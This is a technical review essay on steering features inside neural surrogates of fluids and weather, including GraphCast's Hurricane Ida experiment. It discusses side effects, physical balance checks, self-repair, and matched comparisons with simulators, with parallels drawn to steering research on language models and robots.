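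But a reversing effect is not strong evidence on its own. A random direction with any roughly linear effect on rotation has about a one in two chance of increasing rotation when added and reducing it when subtracted. A direction unrelated to vortices would therefore have the right sign in both the heated fluid and the gases about one time in four.

The pressure fields also suggest that steering may disturb other mechanisms. In the heated fluid, pressure shifted far more than the convection pattern did. In laminar shear flow, subtracting the vortex direction with its spatial structure inverted the pressure pattern instead of flattening it, which Fear and colleagues say is inconsistent with simply reducing vorticity. A vortex turning the other way would not explain the inversion either, because pressure is low at the centre of a vortex whichever way it turns. The averaged direction did not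 invert the pressure, but it needed a larger α (0.7 instead of 0.2) and still made a smaller, less well-formed vortex.

The diffusion direction's side effects are easier to judge. Adding it also enlarged the low-pressure cores and smoothed the differences in velocity, which Fear and colleagues describe as part of the diffusion effect. But if the flow simply carries the dye along, how fast the dye spreads doesn't affect velocity or pressure, so neither should have changed. They list only one simulation with fast-spreading dye and one with slow-spreading dye, so the direction may also contain every other difference between these two flows. Alternatively, Walrus may have learned a general concept of smoothing from systems in which velocity also diffuses, in which case the concept's generality would be causing the error.

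Steering distorted the flow most when α was large. The further a laminar flow was from forming vortices, the larger the α needed to produce one. Fear and colleagues described the pressure and the velocity across the flow at these large values as completely distorted and unphysical. A flow close to forming vortices needed only a small α, and the result looked far more reasonable.

Fear and colleagues report no control with random directions, so we cannot tell how much of this any push of the same size would have caused. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a suitable control for language models, a difference of means calculated after assigning the training examples to the two groups at random. The 28 shear-flow simulations can be split into groups of 18 and 10 in about 13 million ways, so one could build hundreds of such directions for Walrus. Each would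 contain realistic flow patterns but no consistent difference between vortex and laminar flow. If many of them also increased convection with both signs, that result would not depend on vortices.

### Spirals without a fluid

The most surprising result comes from the chemical system, in which two reacting substances spread through space and, depending on the settings, form mazes, spirals, fixed spots or moving spots called gliders. The system has no fluid that could rotate, yet adding the vortex direction turned gliders into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has an abstract representation of "rotation" or "spiralling".

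A simpler explanation is that the push moved Walrus from one pattern it had learned to another. Its training data include spirals from this chemical system, so it can produce them without drawing on fluid dynamics. A disturbance that breaks up a glider could leave curved fragments that Walrus then continues as spirals. The effect would then depend on which patterns a glider can easily turn into, not on what the direction represents.

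Two tests could help distinguish these explanations. If the direction represents rotation, pushing equally hard along the diffusion direction, the speed direction, or directions calculated from randomly labelled data should seldom produce spirals. One could also calculate a spiral direction within the chemical system by subtracting the average activation for gliders from the average for spirals. If the model has an abstract concept of rotation, this direction should be more similar to the vortex direction from shear flow than equivalent directions for spots or mazes are. Until someone runs such tests, the gas result is better evidence for a shared concept than the spirals are, because rotation in the gas rose or fell with the sign of the push and appeared in plausible places.

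### Whether principal components couple more

Hu and colleagues argue that rotating SAE features worked better than rotating principal components in the cylinder study because PCA and raw embeddings "inevitably couple" vortex shedding with unrelated flow physics. They infer this coupling from the sparsity of the SAE and do not measure it. Their closest evidence is that the PCA edit made more nodes in the wake worse, but this measures how well the edit moved the wake, not its effect on anything else.

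Their argument is that every principal component combines all 128 numbers of the embedding, but the same is generally true of an SAE's directions. An SAE is sparse in that only a few features are active at each node. Principal components are also at right angles, so pushing one changes none of the others, while SAE directions have to overlap. PCA could still couple more mechanisms if single components mix several of them, as in the earlier example with a wall and a vortex, but whether they do has to be measured.

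The published scores leave the answer open. Let s be the share of the original squared error that lies inside the wake rectangle. From the gap closed overall and inside the rectangle, the percentage closed outside it is

SAE: (26.1 − 35.0s)/(1 − s)

PCA: (16.0 − 21.0s)/(1 − s)

If s is above 0.72, PCA did better than the SAE outside the wake. If s is above 0.75, the SAE edit also made the flow there worse. Either result is possible, because the rectangle contains only about a fifth of the nodes but much of the wake. Hu and colleagues could settle this by reporting the two errors separately, along with any change in the sheared layers along the channel walls.

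### An off-target score

Comparing side effects requires a list of protected quantities, which the edit should not change. For a vortex edit, these could include the flow upstream of the cylinder and the shear along the channel walls. For a hurricane edit, they could include temperature and wind far from the storm. The storm's own winds are not protected, because a deeper storm should have stronger winds.

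Let ΔT be the change in the intended quantity, ΔQ₁ to ΔQₙ the changes in the protected quantities, and each σ the amount by which that quantity normally varies between unedited forecasts. The off-target score is then

S = √((1/n) Σ(ΔQᵢ/σᵢ)²) / |ΔT/σ_T|

A score of 0.2 means that moving the intended quantity by one standard deviation typically moves the protected ones by 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers have to calculate the score for each forecast before averaging, or warming in one forecast would cancel cooling in another. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny change to the starting state will eventually affect every protected quantity, so researchers should also report how much such a change moves those quantities without steering.

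Side effects need not grow in proportion to the intended effect, so the ranking of two methods can depend on strength. In this made-up example, the entries are changes in the protected quantities, in standard deviations:

| Storm deepens by | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hPa | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 10 hPa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 hPa | 0.80 | 1.28 |

Method B is better for small corrections and worse for large ones. Someone who ran A at 4 hPa and B at 16 hPa would conclude that B is much more disruptive, even though most of the difference comes from the strength. It is therefore better to adjust the methods until they deepen the storm by the same amount, and then compare their side effects. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues did this when they scaled competing vectors to move the Z peak equally far. If a method cannot reach the chosen effect at any strength, that failure is also a result.

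### Side effects in language models

Researchers have measured side effects much more thoroughly in language models. Yang and colleagues compared 23 ways of controlling two models, including prompting and fine-tuning. For each adjustable method, they plotted how strongly the text expressed a chosen concept against the average decline on eleven other measures, such as mathematics, general knowledge and resistance to misuse. Side effects generally increased with the intended effect. No method that edits activations had a stronger intended effect than prompting without also having larger side effects.

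Methods that take a direction from activation statistics or from an SAE, without training it for steering, generally had the worst trade-offs. This group includes the steering directions for Walrus and the single SAE features used in GraphCast.

Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on other tasks, and that steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gain. They take this as a sign that the model's concepts are entangled, since the effect of a generic disturbance would not depend on the direction of steering.

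Their tests in new languages are relevant to transfer between physical systems. For the smaller model, they built directions in English and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Steering with the difference of means increased expression of the concept by 0.31 points, on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and in the new languages. But the loss in relevance to the instruction rose from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the new languages, and the loss in fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. An experimenter who measured only the intended effect would have missed this and called the transfer perfect. Similarly, a vortex direction built from shear flow could produce rotation in a gas but disturb other mechanisms more than it did in shear flow.

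Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) mapped side effects most systematically in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three language models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as conciseness or caution, at five strengths. Another model then scored the resulting texts from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. To measure the side effect for each pair of steered and scored behaviours, they fitted a line of score against steering strength and multiplied its slope by the range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent. Depending on the model, between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects don't come from simply pushing the model in any direction.

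The similarity between two directions, measured by the angle between them, predicted these effects poorly, explaining at most 23% of the variation. The angle is the same whichever direction is steered, so it cannot capture effects that differ between the two, as they often do. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the text disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

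Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by taking the later layers into account. From unsteered text they estimated a matrix W that converts activations at the steering layer into activations a few layers later, and a direction r that detects each behaviour there. A push of δ along a direction v should then change the behaviour by about

δ r·(Wv)

Swapping the two behaviours gives a different product, so the predicted side effect can depend on which behaviour is steered. Among the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the predicted sign was correct in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. For new steering directions, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured profiles of side effects was only about 0.35 to 0.39, so the predictions can help decide which side effects to check but can't replace checking them.

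The formula also implies that the Welch bound, which concerns only the overlap between dictionary directions, can't by itself determine how steering affects a surrogate's forecast. The overlap may have no effect if later layers don't respond to the shared part, and even directions at right angles may affect the same output. There is no need to estimate W in a surrogate, because automatic differentiation can calculate how any predicted quantity responds to a small push along a feature's direction. Doing this for every feature would give a table like Ong and colleagues', with physical quantities in place of behaviours, and would show which features are worth steering before anyone runs a rollout.

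### Side effects in robots

Robot controllers are closer to surrogates, because each action changes the controller's next input. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) tried to make three controllers more tolerant of disturbances such as noisy camera images. They compared a fixed push with a feedback method that measures the feature's strength and pushes harder the further it is from a target level.

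| Success rate with camera noise | No steering | Fixed push | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | 27% | 67% | 59% |
| LingBot-VA | 59% | 38% | 56% |

The fixed push helped Cosmos-Policy greatly and harmed LingBot-VA. With standard errors of about five points, the drop from 59% to 38% is unlikely to be due to chance, while 56% is indistinguishable from no steering. Hong and colleagues had expected steering to be weak in LingBot-VA because its activations for clean and noisy images were hard to tell apart. A direction calculated from two groups that barely differ will consist largely of irrelevant differences, and pushing along it disturbs those irrelevant properties. One could run the same check on Walrus before steering, by testing whether the vortex direction separates vortex from laminar simulations that were not used to calculate it.

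Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered a robot arm by raising the activation of groups of neurons linked to words such as "slow" or "low". Raising the "low" neurons kept the arm lower, and raising the "slow" neurons made the controller predict slower movements. Raising random neurons made little difference. But their main results cover only height and speed. They warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which can't be distinguished by measuring speed. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions while the steered ones were recorded for comparison, so a harmful slowdown could not build up. Letting the arm act on the steered predictions and counting how often it still put the toy on the plate would have shown whether the arm had become careful or stuck.

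## Checking a steered forecast against physics and the simulator

Researchers can check a steered flow or weather forecast against known physical laws and a reference simulator, because a surrogate imitates a physical system. The forecast should obey the laws, and the simulator can calculate what would have happened after a comparable change in the flow. Steered text has no equivalent check, since no equation or program gives the letter a language model should write when it is steered to be angrier. Checking the laws takes little computation, but many different storms would satisfy them. Matching the simulator is much harder because it predicts a particular storm.

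### A stronger Hurricane Ida

The best-known steering experiment on a weather surrogate used feature 3243, the GraphCast feature that best matched the outlines of tropical cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette started GraphCast from the weather of 28 August 2021 at 12:00 UTC, when Hurricane Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly. At each of 40 six-hour steps, ten days in total, they multiplied the feature's activation after the eighth round by 1 + γ and left the rest of the embedding unchanged. They used γ values of −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5.

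Each increase in γ strengthened the hurricane's winds and lowered its central pressure. With every value except 0.5, the storm developed much as Ida did, followed roughly the same path and died out after landfall. At 0.5, it intensified to an unphysical strength. MacMillan and Ouellette write that the other cyclones they tested responded similarly, but they give detailed results only for Ida.

Feedback could explain the runaway. The edit is a percentage of the activation, so if a stronger storm activates the feature more, it also receives a larger push at the next step. Gu and Last provide some evidence that stronger storms do activate it more. When they strengthened Ida by doubling groups of convection or vorticity features, the total activation of feature 3243 after 48 hours rose from about 115 to 163 or 190. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of steering multiplies the storm's strength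 by 1 + 0.2γ relative to the unsteered forecast. After ten steps, the storm would be 0.35 times as strong as in the unsteered forecast with γ = −0.5, 1.22 times as strong with γ = 0.1, and 2.59 times as strong with γ = 0.5.

As with the vortex direction in Walrus, a response that reverses when the push is reversed is not strong evidence that feature 3243 represents hurricanes. The paper does not report steering a control feature or a random direction in the main text or appendices. Gu and Last's later study includes controls, but for two other features.

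### Three physical checks

MacMillan and Ouellette also tested whether the steered storms obeyed three physical relations. The first is conservation of mass. GraphCast describes the atmosphere on surfaces of constant pressure, where the law takes the form

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y + ∂ω/∂p = 0

Here u and v are the horizontal winds, p is pressure, and ω is the rate at which a moving air parcel's pressure changes, which is negative when the air rises. Air that flows together from the sides has to leave upwards or downwards.

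The second is hydrostatic balance, in which the pressure at each height supports the weight of the air above:

∂p/∂z = −ρg

where z is height, ρ is density and g is gravity. Between a lower surface at pressure p₁ and height Z₁ and an upper one at p₂ and Z₂, this fixes the average temperature T of the layer, with a small correction for moisture:

T = g(Z₂ − Z₁)/(R ln(p₁/p₂))

With R = 287 J/(kg K), a layer between 550 and 500 hPa that is 750 metres thick should average about 269 K. If the forecast gives 272 K, the residual is 3 K. The ERA5 record itself departs from hydrostatic balance by around 0.1 K at 500 hPa.

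The third, gradient-wind balance, applies to the air circling the eye of a hurricane. At distance r from the centre,

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

where v is now the speed of the circling wind and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference. At the latitude of the Gulf of Mexico, f is about 0.00007 per second, so a 40 m/s wind 100 kilometres from the eye requires the pressure surface to slope by about 1.9 metres per kilometre. Doubling the slope requires a wind of 58 m/s.

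The steered forecasts largely obeyed the first two relations. For intermediate values of γ, the winds around the eye also closely matched those calculated from the pressure field. This rules out the crudest explanation of the steering effect, that the edit changed the pressure but not the winds. A storm with twice the pressure slope and the old 40 m/s wind would fail the third check badly.

However, a storm of any strength can satisfy all three relations, because they connect its wind, pressure and temperature but don't determine how strong it should be or how fast it should grow. One could even pass the third check without intervening in the network, by deepening the pressure field in the finished forecast and calculating new winds from the formula. Averaging the residual over a large area can also hide an imbalance confined to the storm.

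A surrogate can also fail the gradient-wind check and still forecast storms well. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of another weather surrogate, FourCastNet, with and without the strongest tropical cyclones in the training data. Only the version trained on the full data forecast the intensity of Category 5 storms fairly well. Neither version reproduced gradient-wind balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the version with better forecasts was no closer to it. The fair comparison for a steered storm is therefore with unsteered forecasts from the same surrogate. The steered storm fails the check if it is much less balanced than those forecasts, though it may still be the wrong storm even if it is equally balanced.

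A surrogate can even learn the wind–pressure relation and storm intensity from different datasets. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates newer models on 178 cyclones. The models tested in operational form had been trained further on the starting states of a European weather model. Their storm intensities stayed close to those in ERA5, but they reproduced the wind–pressure relation found in the starting states. A correct wind–pressure relation is therefore little evidence that the surrogate has learned how strong a storm should become.

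A heatwave experiment has the same ambiguity. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) describes steering a heatwave feature in the weather model SONNY, on forecasts for the European heatwave of June 2019. Steering changed both the surface temperature and the height of the 500 hPa surface, which the paper treats as consistent with a blocking high, where the two are tightly linked. But by the hydrostatic formula, warming all the air between 1,000 and 500 hPa by 1 K raises the 500 hPa surface by about 20 metres, whatever caused the warming. Any direction that warmed the air through that depth would therefore be expected to change both.

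### Self-repair

MacMillan and Ouellette ask whether the balanced storms reveal GraphCast's internal concept of a cyclone or only its ability to repair itself. In research on language models, self-repair means that later layers compensate for a disturbance in an earlier one. GraphCast could do this in the eight rounds of message passing that follow the edit, and again at the next step, when the predicted state passes through all 16 rounds. GraphCast also learned from a record in which wind and pressure are nearly always close to balance, so restoring the balance would usually have reduced its training error.

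Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, show how quickly a surrogate can restore it. They worked with Pangu-Weather, which also learned from ERA5. Starting from average winter weather, they lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 metres over part of the North Pacific and left the wind, the temperature and all other levels unchanged. Outside the deep tropics, the atmosphere is rarely in a state like this, because the wind normally blows along the height contours. Pangu-Weather then produced the following changes:

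| Time | Deepest point of the low | Change in the wind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 m | None |
| 1 hour | −89 m | About 5 m/s, blowing into the low |
| 3 hours | −74 m | About 10 m/s, turning clockwise |
| 6 hours | −58 m | Nearly parallel to the height contours |

The real atmosphere adjusts in much the same way, so the result is good evidence that Pangu-Weather has learned some dynamics. But this quick adjustment makes balance a poor test of a feature. GraphCast forecasts in six-hour steps, and if it adjusts as quickly as Pangu-Weather, an arbitrary disturbance to the pressure around a storm could already be close to balance in the first forecast.

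Steering random directions with pushes of the same size would show how much of the balance comes from repair by later rounds. If those forecasts are as well balanced as the steered hurricanes, passing the check is not evidence for feature 3243. Another test is to steer at a later layer, which leaves fewer rounds for repair. Liu and colleagues have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at all 16 layers of GraphCast, so one could edit a cyclone feature after the last round, when only the decoder remains. If the first forecast step were still balanced, later rounds could not have repaired it, and the feature's direction would probably contain wind and pressure changes in the right proportion.

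Self-repair can also make a feature look less important than it is. If later rounds recover the cyclone from other features after an edit, turning the feature down will weaken the storm only slightly, even if the unedited forecast depends on that feature.

### Edits outside the normal range

A disturbance can still be misleading even if the network does not repair it. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that common interventions, including adding mean differences and replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, move activations outside the range a model produces on its own. They call this departure harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a normally silent pathway, like the number b in the earlier made-up surrogate. Whether the departure does harm depends on the claim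 the intervention is meant to support.

Grant and colleagues illustrate the pernicious case with a small network that separates class A from class B. Adding the average difference between the classes turns both of their class B examples into class A, but in one example the whole effect comes through a unit that is zero for every natural input. When they move that edited activation back into the range of real class A activations, it no longer counts as class A. The change of class in that example therefore doesn't show that the intervention found what distinguishes the two classes.

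An edit can also cause a problem that appears only in some contexts. An extended version of the network puts the same edited example in class A when a separate context signal is below 0.75, and in class C when the signal is above 0.75. Without the edit, the signal would have to exceed 1 to produce class C. An edit to GraphCast could similarly produce a plausible hurricane over the warm Gulf of Mexico but a strange result over cold water.

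Small edits reduce this risk. A 10% increase in feature 3243 probably stays within the values seen in other hurricanes, while a 50% increase during a Category 4 storm may not. MacMillan and Ouellette plot the feature against central pressure for storms from 2019 to 2021, so the same data would give its normal range. But even a value inside that range can be inconsistent with the other features. If we halve the feature during a strong hurricane, its value will match a weak storm while the other features still match a strong one.

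Measuring how unusual an edited activation is does not reliably reveal a wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active during interventions. They then tried to identify which successful interventions had worked through these pathways, and scored each detector by the probability that it ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one (guessing gives 0.5). Two measures of distance from normal activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on one task, and at most 0.62 on any task. Some interventions that worked through a planted pathway were closer to normal activations than the genuine ones.

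A better detector measures what happens after the edit. Liu and Chen clamped each later unit to its range in ordinary runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The detector scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

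One could use the same method on GraphCast by recording the range of every unit in rounds 9 to 16 during unsteered forecasts of strong cyclones, clamping the units to those ranges in the steered forecast, and measuring how much of the extra deepening remains. The problem may be rare. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range units, although in Qwen2.5-7B about 30% did in one search that excluded the genuine signal.

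*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a simpler precaution for language models, which is to repeat the steering at the size of a naturally occurring change.

Sometimes an edit is meant to push the forecast outside the normal range. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that steering could generate unlikely storms without computationally demanding ensembles of forecasts, which would be useful for planning. Sun and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. They trained FourCastNet without any samples in which pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, roughly the level of a Category 3 storm in ERA5, and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure falls below 970 hPa. The forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in training, FourCastNet weakened it towards intensities found in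 the training data. A version trained with the same number of samples removed at random, but with all strong cyclones kept, did not have this problem.

A few of the forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because they were unstable and about to blow up. GraphCast's runaway hurricane at γ = 0.5 may be the same kind of failure. Steering a surrogate beyond its training data could therefore produce either an ordinary storm or a numerical breakdown, and balance checks would detect only the breakdown.

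FourCastNet did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from its training data, so it can transfer some of what it learns from similar storms elsewhere. Newer models may also extrapolate better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, the two operational models beat a leading physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. But their training data still included strong storms, so this doesn't test whether they can forecast a storm stronger than any in that data.

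### The matched simulator test

To find out whether a steered storm is the right one, we can make the corresponding physical change in a simulator. For a cyclone feature, the test could work like this:

1. Before steering, choose a physical change that the feature should represent, such as extra heating of the air around the storm's centre for six hours, as stronger condensation would cause.
2. Run a numerical weather model with and without the heating, and subtract one forecast from the other.
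3. Edit the feature in GraphCast for a single six-hour step, let the forecast continue without steering, and subtract the unedited GraphCast forecast.
4. Compare the two differences over the following days in size, timing and location.

Each model's changed run is compared with its own unchanged run because the two models would disagree even without an edit. Suppose the weather model's central pressure is 950 hPa without the heating and 943 hPa with it, while GraphCast's is 965 hPa without the edit and 958 hPa with it. The final pressures differ by 15 hPa, but the pressure drops by 7 hPa in both models.

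The edit should last as long as the physical change it represents. MacMillan and Ouellette steered at all 40 steps, so their experiment corresponds to intervening for ten days, not to starting with a slightly stronger storm. Heating is also easier for a numerical model to handle than a sudden change in pressure. Hakim and Masanam point out that an unbalanced starting state like the one they used causes rapid oscillations in physics-based models.

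The strength of the edit still has to be set. One could choose it on other storms so that the central pressure falls by the same amount in six hours as it does in the weather model. This fits only one number, so the steered forecast after six hours, or away from the centre, is still a prediction.

In the following made-up example, the heating lowers the central pressure by 4 hPa after six hours, and all the edits match that. Entries are differences from the unedited run, in hPa. The last column compares the later central pressures with the simulator's, using

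share reproduced = 1 − Σ(surrogate difference − simulator difference)²/Σ(simulator difference)²

with sums over 12, 18 and 24 hours.

| Run | 6 h | 12 h | 18 h | 24 h | 500 km from the centre, 24 h | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with heating | −4 | −6 | −7 | −6 | −1 | – |
| Feature A | −4 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −1 | 98% |
| Feature B | −4 | −4 | −6 | −7 | −1 | 95% |
| Feature C | −4 | −6 | −7 | −6 | −5 | 100% |
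| Control direction | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 27% |

Feature A's response is nearly right but slightly too weak. Feature B's response peaks six hours late, but its score is almost as high, so the time of the peak needs its own measure. Feature C matches the simulator perfectly at the centre but also lowers the pressure far from the storm five times too much, which only a comparison of whole maps would reveal. With the control direction, GraphCast removes the disturbance within a day. All of these storms could satisfy the gradient-wind equation, because it only requires each storm's winds to fit its pressure field.

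A third pair of runs would show where a mismatch comes from. Hakim and Masanam heated the tropics in Pangu-Weather by adding a small amount to its predicted temperatures at every step. One can heat the storm in GraphCast this way, without steering any feature, and compare the result with the other two pairs. If GraphCast responds correctly to the heating but not to the feature edit, it is the wrong feature or only part of what is needed. If the heating and the edit have the same effect in GraphCast but the simulator disagrees, the feature represents the heating within GraphCast, and GraphCast has learned the physics incorrectly. If only the feature edit matches the simulator, the match is probably a coincidence or the result of tuning.

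### Causal abstraction

The matched test is a version of causal abstraction, in which a simple causal description is a good account of a network if matching interventions on the two have the same effect. In the usual procedure, as Grant and colleagues describe it, a researcher writes a small program meant to describe what the network computes, changes one of the program's variables, and records the new output. The researcher then makes the corresponding change inside the network, often by copying part of an activation from another run, and checks whether the network gives the same output.

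A researcher can change the forecast for a storm either by heating the air and running the simulator or by translating the heating into a feature edit and running the surrogate. If the feature represents the heating, both methods should produce the same change for every storm and every amount of heating the claim covers. Here the simulator replaces the researcher's program, which is an advantage because the simulator existed before anyone proposed the feature, so no one could have written it to fit the network.

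The translation between heating and feature edit has to stay simple. Grant and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear translation can match any network to any causal description. A single multiplier, set using other storms, has little flexibility to create such a match. If researchers fitted a new edit to every storm, the agreement would mostly reflect the fitting.

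The right physical change to choose may also be unclear, because a cyclone feature could represent heating, wind, pressure or storm size. In one of Liu and colleagues' dictionaries, the feature that best followed storm positions followed the pressure pattern less closely than at least one of the next three did. Researchers could try several physical changes on one set of storms and then test the best match on another.

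### The nearest existing tests

Four groups steered a surrogate without running a matching change in a simulator: MacMillan and Ouellette, Gu and Last, Hu and colleagues (in their cylinder work), and Fear and colleagues (in their Walrus work). Gu and Last compared their steered storms with ERA5, but ERA5 records only the weather that occurred, so it can't show what would have happened with more convection.

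Hakim and Masanam come closest to doing the other half of the test, because they made physical changes to a surrogate's weather and looked for the known response. The effects of each local disturbance spread outwards from the source in realistic patterns, although they had expected the effects to reach the whole globe at once because nothing in training prevented it. They judged the results against theory and earlier studies, and suggest a comparison with matching runs of a physics-based model as a next step. Physics-based models differ from one another in detail, so a surrogate should count as correct if its response falls within the spread of several of them.

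A researcher who starts from a steered storm could find the physical change by another method. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradient descent through a weather surrogate to find small changes to the starting weather that lead to a chosen extreme. They turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The new storm's pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. A researcher could search in the same way for starting weather that leads to the steered Ida, then run a numerical model from it. If the numerical model produced a similar storm, the steered forecast would at least be physically possible. If it did not, the search might have exploited a fault in the surrogate. Similarly, Liu and Chen found that optimised interventions in language models often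 worked through the planted pathways.

Some tests don't need a simulator because the physical answer is already known. In Pangu-Weather, Hakim and Masanam found that a low had to be at least about 5 hPa deep at the start to become a hurricane. When they removed all the water vapour, a low that would otherwise have intensified decayed. One could repeat the dry experiment in GraphCast and add the push that strengthens feature 3243 in a moist storm. A real hurricane gets its energy from condensing water, so the dry storm should still decay after a single steered step. If it kept deepening, the feature would lower the pressure without being part of a working hurricane mechanism.

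The full test is computationally feasible for the cylinder flow. COMSOL takes 0.82 seconds per step, so a 600-step simulation takes about eight minutes and a hundred of them take just under 14 hours on one workstation. One could apply a small swirling force to a single vortex in COMSOL, edit the vortex feature at the same nodes of the surrogate, feed the changed velocities back into the rollout, and compare how the two disturbances travel downstream.
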